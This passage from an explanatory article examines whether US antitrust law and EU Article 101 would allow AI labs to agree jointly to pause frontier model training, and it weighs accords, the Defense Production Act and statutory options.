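Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The White House accord wouldn't protect the labs either. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.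 Informal encouragement from officials is no defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions over a scheme to support prices, despite their argument that officials had known of it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies an antitrust defence for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether officials could apply a statute about national defence to a pause in AI training, and they would have to support a pause before sponsoring an agreement.

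Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that makes developers stop at set thresholds, because developers who are obeying a law are not conspiring. They can lawfully lobby for such a statute together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of government since 1961. As of early December 2026, no such statute existed and the developers had not received a waiver.

### European law

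The labs would also need to comply with European law, because they sell in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

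The labs would be holding back a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have reduced it. The labs could therefore seek the exception in Article 101(3) for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission granted such an exemption to washing machine makers that had agreed to stop producing their least efficient models. The Commission could measure that benefit in electricity saved, but the labs would have to prove the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe that never occurred.

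Companies now have to judge for themselves whether the exception applies. If a court later disagrees, the agreement is void, and Lab B can go on training without breaking any contract.
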